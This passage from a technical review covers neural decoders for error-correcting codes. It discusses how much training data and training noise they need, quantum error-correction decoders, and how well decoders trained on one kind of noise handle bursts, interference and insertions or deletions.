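| Both, with the changed training | 5 | 43 |

The full combination matched maximum-likelihood decoding on the (31,16) code. Most of the improvement on that code came from the second decoder and the changed training, so when ECCT failed there, it had typically nearly repaired the block. Longer training would probably also have lowered the figures for ECCT alone, given Le Bidan and colleagues' results on the (63,45) code.

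### How the need for data grows with code length

*Generalization Bounds for Transformer Channel Decoders* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper bound on the gap between ECCT's bit error rate on its training examples and its true bit error rate. For a code of *n* bits and *m* training examples, the bound grows roughly as √*n* and shrinks roughly as 1/√*m*. A code twice as long therefore needs at least twice as many examples for the same guarantee. In small experiments with 12,800 examples, the gap grew with code length, as the theory predicts.

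The bound is too loose to predict an actual error rate. For a single-layer ECCT of the usual width trained on 128 million examples, the bound is about 2 even if the constant for the size of the weights is only 1, and a bit error rate can't exceed 1. Blocking attention between unrelated positions tightens the bound only slightly, because the improvement is inside a logarithm.

The linear growth doesn't hold for every neural decoder either. ECCT learns a separate set of numbers for every bit and every check, so it has more to learn when the code is longer. But Kim and colleagues' recurrent network uses the same weights at every position, and it handled messages 100 times as long as its training examples.

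### Quantum error correction

A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, can suffer a bit flip, a phase flip, which reverses the sign between its two basic states, or both. Measuring the data qubits directly would destroy the information in them, so quantum decoders use something like the syndrome method and work from parity checks on groups of qubits. Different errors can have the same effect on the stored information, so the decoder only has to identify the right class of errors. In *SAQ*, Zenati and Nachmani (2026) trained a Transformer to do this on simulated errors and tested it on toric codes. They measured its threshold, the error rate below which a larger code gives better protection. The threshold was 10.99% for independent flips, compared with 11.0% for the best possible decoder, and 18.6% when all three kinds of error were equally likely, compared with 18.9%. These thresholds assume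 that the parity checks are always measured correctly.

Real machines sometimes misread checks, so they repeat them in rounds. Google DeepMind's AlphaQubit uses a Transformer to process each round and a recurrent network to carry information between rounds. *Machine Learning Approaches to Decoding Topological Quantum Codes* (2026) notes that full attention becomes too slow for real-time use on larger codes, because the computation grows with the square of the number of check results. PRISM, the decoder in *Machine-learning decoders for fusion-based quantum computing in real time* (2026), builds on a design that limits attention to checks that the same fault can trigger. In *Machine Learning Decoding of Circuit-Level Noise for Bivariate Bicycle Codes*, Blue, Avlani and colleagues trained a recurrent Transformer on codes that pack many protected qubits into one block. On a code that protects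 12 qubits of information with 72 physical ones, at a physical error rate of 0.1%, it made almost five times fewer errors than BP-OSD, a conventional decoder that combines belief propagation with ordered statistics decoding. It still made about five times as many as a decoder that finds the single most likely error. On the 144-qubit version, it was less accurate than BP-OSD but still faster.

### What the simulations omit

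Most results for ordinary codes assume independent Gaussian noise on each bit. Real radio links also have interference, fading and bursts. Kim and colleagues, unusually, also tested a bursty channel. None of these simulations includes an adversary who chooses the errors. A network that matches maximum-likelihood decoding on simulated noise is therefore close to optimal for that noise, but could be much further from the best possible decoder on a real link.

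Quantum simulations simplify in a similar way. Zenati and Nachmani list imprecise gates, faulty equipment, the surrounding environment and measurement as sources of error, but their noise model reduces all of these to random flips at fixed rates. Blue and colleagues also simulate faults in the gates and measurements, which is more realistic. Errors in real devices can also be correlated between qubits, in patterns specific to each machine.

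Conventional decoders also depend on a noise model, but engineers can retrain a network on recorded noise without first finding a formula for that noise. To label the recordings, they need to know what the sender transmitted. They can send a known test message over a radio link, but on a quantum computer they can't observe which errors occurred and can only check at the end whether the stored information survived.

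## How much noise should the training data contain?

Learned decoders often do better when trained with more noise than they will encounter in use, although training at the true noise level is best in theory if data is unlimited. On a fairly clean channel, nearly every damaged message is easy to repair, so training at the true level provides very few hard cases. Too much noise is also harmful, because it adds many examples that train the network toward the wrong answer.

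### The case for matching

*One Size Fits All* (Gnansambandam and Chan, 2020) gives a short proof that, on average, it is best to match the training noise to the noise the network will face in use. Ideal training finds the network with the lowest average loss on the training noise. If the noise in use has the same distribution, that network also has the lowest average loss in use. Real training has a limited number of examples and may not find the best network, so matching may not be best in practice.

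*Outstanding Bit Error Tolerance of Resistive RAM-Based Binarized Neural Networks* (Hirtzlin, Bocquet and colleagues, 2019) is often cited in support of matching training noise to test noise, but its experiment corrupted the network's weights instead of its inputs. The weights were all +1 or −1, so a memory chip could store each one as a single bit. The researchers wanted to use low-energy memory that makes errors, so they flipped random weights during training and different random weights during testing.

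On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, each network was most accurate when weights were flipped at the same rate in testing as in training. With 15% of the weights flipped, the network trained at that rate recognised 95.9% of digits, compared with 30.4% for a network trained without flips. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the same comparison gave 81.5% and 62.2%, but networks trained with flips did no worse when tested with fewer of them. The CIFAR-10 result therefore supports training with flips, but not matching the test rate exactly.

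Hirtzlin and colleagues attribute the MNIST peak to the black-and-white images. Each neuron counts how many of its inputs agree with their weights, and switches on if the count passes a threshold. When nearly all pixels are pure black or white, flipping weights shifts the average count, and the thresholds adapt to that shift during training. When a network was trained with 30% of its weights flipped and then run with none flipped, 48% of the first-layer neurons gave the same output for every image, compared with 13% when 30% were also flipped when it ran. A network that reads raw bits also has two-valued inputs, so it might have a similar problem.

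### A rule based on channel capacity

Kim and colleagues found that matching was unreliable for their convolutional-code decoder. They propose this rule instead:

training SNR = min(test SNR, 10 log₁₀(2²ʳ − 1)).

SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, and *r* is the code rate (message bits divided by transmitted bits). For a code of rate 1/2, 2²ʳ is 2, so the second term is 10 log₁₀(1), or 0 dB. For a code of rate 1/3, 2²ʳ is about 1.587, so the second term is 10 log₁₀(0.587), or −2.31 dB.

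| Test SNR | Training SNR, rate 1/2 | Training SNR, rate 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| −4 dB | −4 dB | −4 dB |
| −1 dB | −1 dB | −2.31 dB |
| 4 dB | 0 dB | −2.31 dB |

A lower signal-to-noise ratio means more noise, so the rule sets the training noise to the channel's own level when the channel is very noisy, and to a fixed, higher level when the channel is cleaner. If the receiver reads each measurement as a 0 or a 1, about 5.6% of bits are wrong at 4 dB and 16% at 0 dB. A rate-1/2 decoder meant for a 4 dB channel would therefore train at 0 dB, with almost three times as many flipped bits as the channel produces.

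The fixed level is the signal-to-noise ratio at which the channel's Shannon capacity equals the code's rate, *r*. With Gaussian noise, the capacity is ½ log₂(1 + *S*), where *S* is the signal-to-noise ratio as a linear ratio, not in decibels, so the fixed level is *S* = 2²ʳ − 1. Kim and colleagues argue that at this level many received blocks lie near the boundary between two codewords, where the decision is hardest. On a much cleaner channel, where the target may be one wrong bit in a million, almost every block is far from a boundary, so matched training would waste most of its examples. On a channel noisier than the fixed level, matched training already includes plenty of hard blocks.

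Kim and colleagues call this a crude estimate. They tested codes of six rates from 1/2 to 1/7, and the best training levels followed the formula apart from a small shift. They didn't apply it strictly when they trained their rate-1/3 decoder for turbo codes, which combine two convolutional codes, at −1 dB. *Model-Driven DNN Decoder for Turbo Codes* (2020) concludes that the best training level depends on more than the code rate. Its decoder learned quickly and stayed stable when trained at 0 dB, but soon overfitted at 2, 3 or 4 dB.

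The rule also applies only to decoders. *Turbo Autoencoder* (2019) describes a system that learns the encoder too. Its code was most reliable when the encoder's training noise matched the test noise, with the decoder trained at 0 dB throughout. This is probably because the encoder must produce codewords that suit the actual channel, while the decoder mainly benefits from training on hard cases.

The same reasoning can extend to bit flips, although Kim and colleagues didn't test this. A binary symmetric channel has a capacity of 1/2 when 11% of bits flip, so a decoder for a rate-1/2 code would train at that flip rate for use on any cleaner channel. For the version 3-L QR code, the flip rate would be about 3.4%, or 20 flips in the encoding region. These rates would suit a decoder that uses the check bits, which the QR network made little use of.

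### Why extra noise helps, and when it stops helping

Peters (2025), in *Sample importance for data-driven decoding*, explains the benefit of extra noise by asking what a network can learn from each example. An example here is a syndrome labelled with the error that caused it. Peters compares the label with the answers of a maximum-likelihood decoder and of a simpler existing decoder, the baseline:

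- A good example has the label that the maximum-likelihood decoder would choose.
- A bad example has any other label, because the error that occurred was not the likeliest one.
- An important example is a good example that the baseline gets wrong.

A network's success rate can exceed the baseline's by at most the total probability of important examples. If the baseline already handles almost every example, that probability is tiny, so very little of the training data can help the network do better.

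Peters's main experiment used an eight-fold repetition code in which four copies flipped with a probability of 10% and the other four with 7%. The checks show which copies disagree but not which group is right, so every syndrome has exactly two explanations, such as flips in three particular copies or flips in the other five. The baseline chose the explanation with fewer flips and guessed when both had four. A network could beat it only by learning to break those ties based on which copies were noisier.

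In effect, the network must either accept or reverse the baseline's answer. Accepting is nearly always right, so the network is trained on few examples where it should reverse the answer, a problem called class imbalance. Bad examples sometimes mark the wrong choice as correct, which adds label noise.

Under the strict definition, only about one example in 1,300 is important. Peters puts the share at about one in 400, but that is the share of all examples with four flips. About 60% of those are good, and the baseline guesses half of the good ones correctly.

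Either way, a training set of 2,000 examples, the size Peters used, would contain only about five ties, although the code has 35 different ones. Peters therefore multiplied all the flip probabilities in the training data by the same factor ("turning the knob" in the paper). The table gives the expected numbers in a set of 2,000, calculated from the flip probabilities.

| Type of example | True flip rates | Three times the true rates |
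|---|---|---|
| Four flips, teaching the right answer | 3 | 113 |
| Four flips, teaching the wrong answer | 2 | 69 |
| Five or more flips, teaching the wrong answer | 0.4 | 58 |

Tripling the rates gives about five examples per tie on average, enough for a network to start learning which answer is more common. But misleading examples increase even faster than useful ones.

Peters trained about 4,000 decoders of three types: plain networks, convolutional networks and Transformers. For each type, the best decoder trained with noise above the true rate made 5 to 10 times fewer errors than the best one trained at the true rate. As the training noise increased, the decoders' error rate fell at first, then began to rise at about three times the true noise rate.

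Bad examples cause part of the harm by increasing the amount of data a network needs. Peters also calculated that at about 3.7 times the true noise rates, the most likely explanation of some syndromes changes, so the network learns wrong answers for the real channel.

This repetition code is a toy problem. Two thousand examples are enough to estimate how much the flip rates differ, and an ordinary decoder with that information could break the ties correctly. But Peters found the same U-shaped curve in a more realistic test on the surface code, a quantum code laid out on a grid. The test had nine data qubits, five rounds of checks and a base error rate of 0.1%. Raising the error rate in training helped up to about ten times the true rate for every training set, from about 131,000 to 8.4 million examples.

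Another surface-code test gave each qubit a different error rate. Raising all the rates in proportion during training improved the decoders. Training with a single higher rate for every qubit didn't help on average, although it could help when real examples were scarce. Extra training noise should therefore preserve the pattern of the real noise where possible.

Larger quantum decoders also benefit from noisy training. In *Scalable Neural Decoders for Practical Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation*, Gu, Bonilla Ataides and colleagues (2026) trained each model at a single high noise level. The models still worked on much cleaner simulated hardware, with failure rates down to about two in 100 billion and no sign of an error floor. If the training data were that clean, it would contain almost no cases the network could get wrong.

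Easy examples still have some value. *A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes* (2025) reports that one network must have made very few mistakes in the second half of its training, yet the examples it got right still helped. The usual loss keeps falling as the probability the network assigns to the right answer rises from, say, 0.9 to 0.99, so training on an example it already gets right can still improve the weights.

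### Choosing the training errors directly

Raising the noise level produces more hard examples, but it also changes everything else in the training data. An engineer can instead generate many examples and select a useful mixture.

*Doing More With Less* (Ismail, Le Bidan and colleagues, 2025) compared four training mixtures for the (31,21) BCH code, using four million examples of each to train the same type of recurrent network. At the noise level used, about 5% of bits flip, so three-quarters of damaged blocks have only one or two flipped bits. A standard decoder for this code always repairs such blocks.

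The mixtures differed in how the researchers chose the examples:

- The reference set kept the examples in the proportions that ordinary channel noise produced.
- Another set contained equal numbers of error patterns with one flip, two flips and so on, up to a maximum.
- A third used altered noise that produced more blocks near the boundary between two codewords.
- The last contained equal numbers of examples for each of the code's 1,023 possible syndromes with a failed check.

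The training sets based on boundary cases and on equal syndromes gave the lowest block error rates, and neither was clearly better than the other. Both had far more patterns with three or four flips than the reference set, and far fewer with one. On the longer (63,45) code, training on 32 million selected examples worked slightly better than training on 100 million ordinary ones.

All four sets used the maximum-likelihood decoder's answers as labels, so they contained almost no bad examples in Peters's sense. This removes one of the main drawbacks of adding hard cases. *Multilevel MIMO Detection with Deep Learning* (2018) had already argued that the right label is the best decoder's answer, whatever the sender transmitted. If that answer takes too much computation and the transmitted message has to serve as the label, the training noise must be moderate, so that the set has enough hard cases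 but not too many misleading labels.

### Changing the noise during training

Starting with strong noise can prevent a network from learning at all. *Machine-learning decoders for fusion-based quantum computing in real time* describes a decoder whose loss could stall at about 0.69, the value it would have if the network gave every answer a probability of 50% regardless of the input. Its developers avoided this by starting with a low error rate and gradually raising it. *Machine Learning Optimal Quantum Error Correction Thresholds* (2026) reports a similar collapse at high noise. The researchers trained a network at their lowest noise level and then fine-tuned it at each higher one, which also required less training overall.

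Training can also start with strong noise and move to weaker noise. *Learning Neural Decoding with Parallelism and Self-Coordination for Quantum Error Correction* (2025) recommends starting at an error rate of about 0.5%, so that the network learns difficult cases early, and fine-tuning at about 0.1%. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results for starting with weaker noise, because strong noise is a good starting point only if the network can still find a pattern in it. An engineer could start with strong noise and restart with weaker noise if the loss stalls at the level of guessing.

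With a gradual schedule, however, a network can forget what it learned in an earlier stage. To avoid this, Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, switched the noise on and off throughout training. Their image classifiers trained on noisy images in one of every five passes through the data and on clean images in the rest. This worked better than schedules that moved once between clean and noisy images, in either direction, and gave higher accuracy on clean images than training on clean images alone. The sudden switches can destabilise training, so the team scaled the weight changes in noisy passes to 0.4 times their typical size in the last clean pass.

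### Mixing noise levels and clean examples

An engineer can mix several noise levels instead of changing the level over time. *MIST* (2019) describes a training method for decoders that draws a new signal-to-noise ratio for every example, uniformly from a chosen set.

Gnansambandam and Chan found that image denoisers trained on equal shares of each noise level were often much worse than specialised ones at low noise but close to them at high noise. This is probably because larger errors remain in very noisy images after denoising, and these dominate the average loss.

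Their remedy requires a specialised network for each noise level as a benchmark, and a limit on how far the general network may fall behind:

1. Train the general network on the expected mixture of noise levels.
2. Measure how far it falls behind the specialised network at each level.
3. Increase the share of examples at levels where the gap exceeds the limit.
4. Retrain and repeat.

The result gives up some average accuracy to avoid very poor accuracy at any one noise level. Gnanasambandam and Chan prove that the procedure finds the best compromise under certain conditions, but deep networks generally don't meet them, so for deep networks the procedure is only an approximation.

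The right share of clean examples depends on the network's task. *Performance Evaluation of Channel Decoding With Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that a decoder trained without noise never learns to handle errors, while one trained on nothing but noise can't learn the structure of the code. *Active Deep Decoding of Linear Codes* (2019) notes that training fails when nearly all the received words are correct or nearly all are very noisy.

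Ismail and colleagues left out every block that passed all its checks, because a receiver can accept such a block without using the network. A network that reads the text straight from the bits, like the QR decoder, cannot skip clean inputs this way, so it must learn to handle them. *Brain-Informed Speech Separation for Cochlear Implants* (2026) gives specific proportions for a different task, in which a brain recording helps a system pick out the voice a listener is following. The brain signal was clean 30% of the time, had the current scheduled noise level 65% of the time, and had a lower random level 5% of the time. Those proportions are reasonable to try first in other systems, but there is no reason to expect them to be the best for reading bits.

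### When the true noise level is unknown

For a decoder that relies on a code, knowing an upper limit on the channel's noise may be enough to choose the training noise. Kim and colleagues' rule sets the same training noise for every channel cleaner than a fixed level, so a rate-1/2 decoder would train at 0 dB whether the real channel was at 2 dB or 6 dB.

The exact noise level matters more for a network that also uses the probability of each message, because it should give that probability less weight when the channel is cleaner. A network trained on text with no error-correcting code and 10% of its bits flipped would give the received bits too little weight on a channel that flips 1%, and would be more likely to replace an unusual name with a common one.

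When the noise varies, the network can receive an estimate of the current noise level as an extra input. If the sender occasionally transmits a known test message, the receiver can estimate the level by counting the errors. *A Scalable Training Strategy for Blind Multi-Distribution Noise Removal* (2023) lists two other methods that work for Gaussian noise on images. One removes the constants a network normally adds at each layer, which makes it much less sensitive to the noise level. The other rescales each image so that its noise matches the training level. Rescaling can't help with plain bit flips, because a 1 produced by a flip looks the same as a correct 1.

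An engineer can train several networks at different noise levels and compare them. Gruber and colleagues did this for channel decoders by dividing each network's bit error rate by that of the best possible decoder and averaging the result over a range of test noise levels. If some real data is available, the engineer should use it to choose among the networks. Peters selected among decoders using data at the true error rate, and suggests that an earlier study may have found extra noise harmful because it skipped this step.

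Peters also suggests a way to find the upper limit on training noise without training a network. The engineer tunes a conventional decoder to progressively higher error rates and tests each version at the true rate. The tuned rate at which accuracy drops sharply is probably too high for training as well. In the surface-code test with five rounds of checks, this drop occurred close to the best training rate for the networks.

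A small amount of real data can also correct a poor guess about the noise. According to *Machine Learning Approaches to Decoding Topological Quantum Codes*, Google DeepMind's AlphaQubit trained first on billions of simulated examples and then on recordings from the quantum processor it would be used on. The simulation provided enough hard cases, and the recordings adjusted the decoder to errors that the simulation had modelled badly.

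## Does training on one kind of error protect against another?

Training on one kind of error protects only partly against another. Some neural decoders trained on steady Gaussian noise withstand occasional strong interference better than standard decoders do, but training on the interference itself helps much more. There is less evidence on true bursts, which damage a run of neighbouring bits. In theory, a decoder that is ideal for either scattered flips or bursts should do badly on the other.

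### Why bursts need a different decoder

*Keep the bursts and ditch the interleavers* (An, Médard and Duffy, 2020) used a bursty channel that makes no errors in its good state and flips every bit in its bad state. If such a channel flips 1% of bits overall, in bursts that average five bits, a 127-bit block arrives undamaged about 77% of the time, compared with 28% on a binary symmetric channel with the same flip rate.

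But the damaged blocks contain more flips. The standard decoder for BCH(127,106), a code with 106 message bits and 21 check bits, repairs up to three flips per block, so it would fail on about 13% of blocks on the bursty channel and 4% on the symmetric one.

Bursts also change which errors are likely. On the symmetric channel, a particular pair of flips is about a million times as likely as a particular set of five. On the bursty channel, bursts rarely start but usually continue once they do, so a particular run of five flips is about 1,000 times as likely as two particular flips in separate places.

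A decoder for this code can't be ideal for both channels. The 21 check bits have about 2.1 million possible results, and the decoder can link each result to only one damage pattern. The ideal decoder for the symmetric channel links each result to the pattern with the fewest flips, while the ideal decoder for the bursty channel favours patterns with few bursts. The table gives each decoder's estimated repair rates for three kinds of damage, assuming, as in the earlier QR estimate, that the code spreads damage patterns evenly over the check results.

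| Damage to the block | Ideal decoder for scattered flips | Ideal decoder for bursts |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate flips | 100% | 99.8% |
| Three separate flips | 100% | about 20% |
| One run of five flips | almost never | over 99.9% |

A network that learned perfectly from scattered flips would match the middle column. Real networks learn imperfectly, so they may also be less specialised. A network that receives each bit's reliability has more information than this calculation assumes.

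The position of a burst is a hidden variable. If it were known, the decoder could treat the affected bits as erasures. Instead, the decoder must infer the position and the message together from the same damaged data.

An and colleagues' decoder, GRAND-MO, does this without a neural network. It tries damage patterns from most to least likely and stops at the first one whose removal leaves a valid codeword. As bursts became longer at a fixed flip rate, the standard decoder got worse and GRAND-MO generally got better. With highly clustered errors, its advantage exceeded 3 dB at a block error rate of one in a thousand. It occasionally repaired blocks with more than 100 flipped bits.

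Even a decoder matched to burst errors can't correct them well with every code. Reed–Muller codes have codewords with groups of 1s that resemble bursts, so a burst can turn one codeword into another. Even slight clustering of errors worsened GRAND-MO's performance by almost 1 dB on such a code. A network trained on bursts would have the same problem.

### Kim and colleagues' burst experiment

Kim and colleagues tested a neural decoder for turbo codes on noise that resembles radar interfering with a phone signal. Each received symbol is

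*y* = *x* + *z* + *w*,

where *x* is the transmitted value, +1 or −1, and *z* is ordinary Gaussian noise. The extra noise *w* is zero for most symbols, but with a small probability ρ it is a second Gaussian value with a much larger spread.

Kim and colleagues call this noise bursty, but it hits each symbol independently, so the damaged symbols don't form runs. It therefore tests resistance to rare, severe damage rather than to burst errors in the usual sense. The decoder still has to infer which symbols were hit.

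They compared two versions of the network, one trained on Gaussian noise alone and another that started from the same weights and trained further on the bursty noise. They also tested a standard turbo decoder, both alone and with two rules that engineers use against such interference. Both rules apply to bits whose evidence is suspiciously strong. One treats those bits as erasures, and the other caps the strength of their evidence at a threshold.

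The standard turbo decoder failed completely without these rules. The network trained only on Gaussian noise did better, so its training transferred to some extent. The fine-tuned network beat both rules at one of the three interference strengths tested and came close to the better rule at the other two. Fine-tuning therefore helped, but an engineer who knows what the interference looks like can get much of the benefit from a simple threshold.

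Other tests showed some transfer from Gaussian noise. Kim and colleagues' Gaussian-trained decoder did much better than the standard one on heavy-tailed noise, which produces extreme values more often than Gaussian noise does. *TinyTurbo* (2022) describes another learned turbo decoder trained on Gaussian noise. Without retraining, it was significantly more robust than standard turbo decoders to interference on 1% of symbols. It also did better on two simulated mobile phone channels in which the signal arrives by several paths.

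### How misplaced confidence spreads damage

A decoder designed for Gaussian noise treats an unusually large measurement as unusually strong evidence. Suppose the sender transmits either +1 or −1, the Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the receiver measures +6. If there were no other noise, the odds that the sender transmitted +1 would be about 160,000 to 1. But if 5% of symbols also receive interference with a standard deviation of 5, this symbol is almost certainly one of them, and the odds fall to 1.6 to 1. The decoder should give this symbol very little weight, but a decoder designed for Gaussian noise gives it more weight than almost any other.

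A turbo decoder makes this mistake worse because it works in rounds. Each round produces a probability for every message bit and passes these probabilities to the next round, which combines them with a different set of check bits. Jiang, Kannan and colleagues (2019) explain in *DEEPTURBO* that one corrupted bit can thereby mislead the decoder about other bits.

Kim and colleagues demonstrated the problem by adding a large pulse to the 50th symbol of a 100-symbol codeword. They ran one round of the fine-tuned network and one round of BCJR, the algorithm inside a standard turbo decoder. Both made errors near the middle of the codeword, but BCJR assigned its wrong answers much more extreme probabilities, which caused errors in other bits in later rounds. The network's more moderate probabilities made its errors easier to correct in later rounds.

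The network in the pulse test had already trained on bursty noise, so the test doesn't show that Gaussian training alone produces this lower confidence. The test on heavy-tailed noise is better evidence, because the Gaussian-trained network was overconfident there too, but less so than the standard decoder.

Part of the difference may come from the decoder's design. In each round, a standard turbo decoder scales the received value of a message bit by its estimate of the noise and uses the result directly. Kim and colleagues' network has no such direct link and needs no noise estimate. Jiang and colleagues credit this design for some of the network's robustness to unexpected noise.

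Their own decoder, DEEPTURBO, uses different weights in each round and passes five numbers per bit between rounds instead of one. After training on radar-like and heavy-tailed noise, it made significantly fewer errors on both than Kim and colleagues' design. They attribute this to the separate weights, which let each round do a different job.

### Retraining the encoder as well

When the sender and receiver can both change, a network can learn a new code for the interference. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *LEARN Codes*, trained a recurrent encoder and decoder together on Gaussian noise. They then tested three ways of dealing with heavy-tailed and radar-like noise:

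- With no retraining, the learned system already did better than a convolutional code with its standard decoder.
- Retraining only the decoder improved it further.
- Retraining both the encoder and the decoder gave the best results.

They also tried retraining the encoder in other combinations, but found no further advantage.

In one radar test, the decoder had to output each bit after seeing at most ten more. The fully retrained system made about one-tenth as many errors as a convolutional code protected by one of the engineering rules. On heavy-tailed noise, it matched or beat convolutional codes whose decoders knew the exact noise statistics.

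The team altered individual message bits and received symbols to see what training had changed. The encoder trained on heavy-tailed noise spread the effect of each message bit over more symbols, so one ruined symbol destroyed less of the evidence for that bit. The decoder trained on the same noise reacted less to a large pulse. Retraining only the decoder can make it react less to extreme values, but can't spread the message over more symbols.

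The comparison with convolutional codes somewhat favours the learned system, because its encoder can transmit any value while a convolutional code transmits only two. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their gain on Gaussian noise came from this freedom. Changing the encoder is also harder than changing the decoder, since communication standards usually fix the encoder and let manufacturers choose the decoder.

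### Learned codes and true bursts

In *Turbo Autoencoder with a Trainable Interleaver* (2021), Chahine, Jiang and colleagues tested learned codes on damage to neighbouring symbols. The codes turned 40 message bits into 120 transmitted symbols. They first trained two systems on a channel with Gaussian noise and fading, meaning that the signal strength varies. One system shuffled the message bits into a fixed random order before part of the encoding, and the other learned the order.

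The next test added strong noise to a run of neighbouring symbols at a random position. Both systems did slightly better than the turbo code used in 4G phones. After 100 epochs of further training with bursts, both improved greatly, and the system with the learned order went from being the worse of the two on bursts to the better. A ranking of decoders on steady noise may therefore be a poor guide to which will adapt best to bursts.

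Chahine and colleagues next replaced the random noise in the burst with a chirp, a jamming signal that rises in frequency. Without more training, the burst-trained systems did better than the 4G code. Training on one kind of burst seems to help with another, but they didn't compare these systems with the same systems before burst training, so it isn't clear how much of the robustness came from that training.

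The system with the learned order did better on plain Gaussian noise after training on a fading channel than after training on Gaussian noise itself, but the other system didn't benefit. Chahine and colleagues suspect that the varying signal strength kept the training from settling on a poor solution.

### Adapting from a few examples

Fine-tuning works well but can take too much data for a channel that changes quickly. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *MIND*, trained a decoder to adapt with as few new examples as possible, an approach called meta-learning. Each round of training goes through the following steps:

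1. Pick several channels from the training set.
2. For each channel, copy the current weights θ and adjust the copy slightly, using 100 blocks from that channel.
3. Test each adjusted copy on new blocks from the same channel.
4. Change θ so that the adjusted copies would have done better.

The adjustment in step 2 is θ′ = θ − α∇*L*(θ), where *L* is the loss on that channel, ∇*L* is the direction in which *L* rises fastest, and α sets the size of the adjustment. MIND optimizes the weights to work well after this adjustment, whereas ordinary training on a mixture of channels optimizes them to work well without it.

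| Method | Blocks from the new channel | Adjustments to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| MIND, one step | 100 | 1 |
| MIND, ten steps | 1,000 | 10 |

The training channels had Gaussian, heavy-tailed or radar-like noise. After one adaptation step on a channel from this set, MIND performed almost as well as a decoder trained only for that channel. A decoder trained in the ordinary way on a mixture of these channels started out performing about as well as MIND, but got worse after one adaptation step.

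One step of MIND helped on radar noise with a standard deviation of 100, far above the training maximum of 5, and ten steps helped more. But such strong interference is easy to recognise, because a measurement of 80 can't be ordinary noise. The test is therefore weaker evidence that MIND can adapt to subtle changes or to errors that come in runs.

Jiang and colleagues expect MIND to work only on channels related to its training set. It also needs more known data than a typical receiver gets. At a code rate of 1/2, 100 blocks of 100 message bits require 20,000 transmitted symbols that the receiver already knows.

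### Channels with memory, and the missing experiment

Other learned decoders have been trained directly on channels with memory. *An Iterative BP-CNN Architecture for Channel Decoding* (2017) combines belief propagation with a convolutional network. Belief propagation first estimates the message, and from that the noise. The network uses correlations between neighbouring symbols to improve the noise estimate, and belief propagation then runs again.

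*Turbo Autoencoder* reports that learned decoders beat a standard turbo decoder on a channel that switched between two noise levels. The levels were only 2 dB apart, so the channel was much milder than one with severe bursts.

Neural polar decoders learn from examples without being told whether the channel has memory. *Data-Driven Neural Polar Codes for Unknown Channels With and Without Memory* (2023) tests them on several channels with memory against the best decoding rule, which takes computation that grows with the cube of the number of channel states. *Code Rate Optimization via Neural Polar Decoders* (2025) uses similar benchmarks, including the Ising channel, where each output is equally likely to copy the current input or the previous one. Each decoder is tested on the same channel it was trained on, so the results show that a network can learn to handle memory, but not whether training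 on one kind of error protects against another.

In 2026, Yue and colleagues trained a language model only on independent flips, and it still helped on Gilbert–Elliott bursts, although they had to change how much weight the decoder gave it. *BP-based qLDPC Decoding under Long-range Correlated Noise* (2026) tested conventional quantum decoders designed for independent errors on correlated errors, keeping each error's average probability the same. Most of the resulting loss in performance occurred because the decoders relied on that average while the actual error rate varied. Better information about the current noise level recovered some of the loss. An estimate of the current noise might similarly help a network trained on independent flips.

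Nobody seems to have published a full cross-test of flip-trained and burst-trained decoders. Such a test would train one network on independent flips and another on runs of flips, using the same code and average flip rate, and then test each on both kinds of error. Comparing these with a third network trained on a mixture would show how much accuracy a network loses by learning to handle both.

None of the existing experiments fully tests this. Kim and colleagues used interference that didn't come in runs. Chahine and colleagues used real runs, but they don't report whether burst training made their systems worse on a channel without bursts. Yoda and colleagues trained their second QR network on flips and bursts together, so its results can't separate the effects of the two.

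### Does interleaving make burst training unnecessary?

Interleaving spreads a burst over many codewords, so a decoder trained on independent flips could be enough if the interleaving is deep, but deep interleaving adds delay. An and colleagues found that a standard decoder for BCH(127,106) needed interleaving over hundreds of packets, or tens of thousands of bits, to do as well as it does on independent errors. At one megabit per second, 30,000 bits take 30 milliseconds to send, while a single 127-bit packet takes about 0.13 milliseconds. *High-Throughput VLSI Architecture for GRAND Markov Order* (2021) notes that the delay grows with the channel's memory, since longer bursts need more spreading.

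That delay matters for remote control and other live links, but much less for stored data, because a disk drive or QR reader can collect a whole block before decoding it.

Interleaving hides the clustering of errors, which GRAND-MO uses to decode, so GRAND-MO did 1 to 4 dB better without interleaving than the standard decoder did with deep interleaving. Burst decoders can also be fast, since a chip design for GRAND-MO can decode 128-bit codewords at an average of up to 52 gigabits per second. A neural decoder would need to offer something more, such as the ability to learn a burst pattern that no simple model describes.

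GRAND-MO's advantage depends on knowing how often bursts start and how long they last. *Closed-Loop Bayesian Bandit Encoder with GRAND Receiver for a Bursty Interference Channel* (2026) proposes learning the interference's properties during use and adjusting the decoder and the choice of code to match. If the bursts are unpredictable and some delay is acceptable, interleaving is probably safer than training a network on a guessed burst pattern.

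### Insertions and deletions

Training on flips and bursts doesn't prepare a network for lost or extra bits. A flip changes one position, but a deletion shifts everything after it. If the first of the 32 bits in "safe" disappears, 17 of the 31 remaining bits land in positions that should hold the opposite value. A decoder that treats these mismatches as flips has too many errors to correct, although only one bit is missing.

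The hidden variable is the drift, the number of insertions so far minus the number of deletions. Engineers can help the decoder track it by inserting known markers at regular intervals. If a marker arrives one place early, the decoder can infer that a bit has probably been deleted since the previous marker.

Streit, Weindel and Heckel (2025), in *Transformer-Based Decoding in Concatenated Coding Schemes Under Synchronization Errors*, trained a Transformer called BCJRFormer to decode messages whose symbols may have shifted. For each position in the original message, its input compares the known or possible values with the received symbols at every plausible shift, so the Transformer doesn't have to learn that symbols can shift. On short binary messages with the marker 001 after every six bits, BCJRFormer's bit error rate closely matched that of the BCJR algorithm, which is optimal here when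 given the true error rates.

The Transformer's main advantage appears when the receiver has several damaged copies of a message. DNA storage, which encodes data in synthetic DNA, usually produces several readings of each strand. BCJR's computation grows exponentially with the number of copies and becomes impractical beyond about four, while BCJRFormer's grows only with the square of that number.

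The shortcut of training on the all-zeros codeword alone also does not work for insertions and deletions. Deleting a bit from a row of zeros only shortens the row, so the shift is much easier to handle than in an alternating string. Streit and colleagues therefore had to train on varied codewords.

The training data also needed enough errors. With a simpler form of input, the networks failed to learn alignment when insertions and deletions each had a probability below about 0.3%, probably because the data contained too few examples of a shift.

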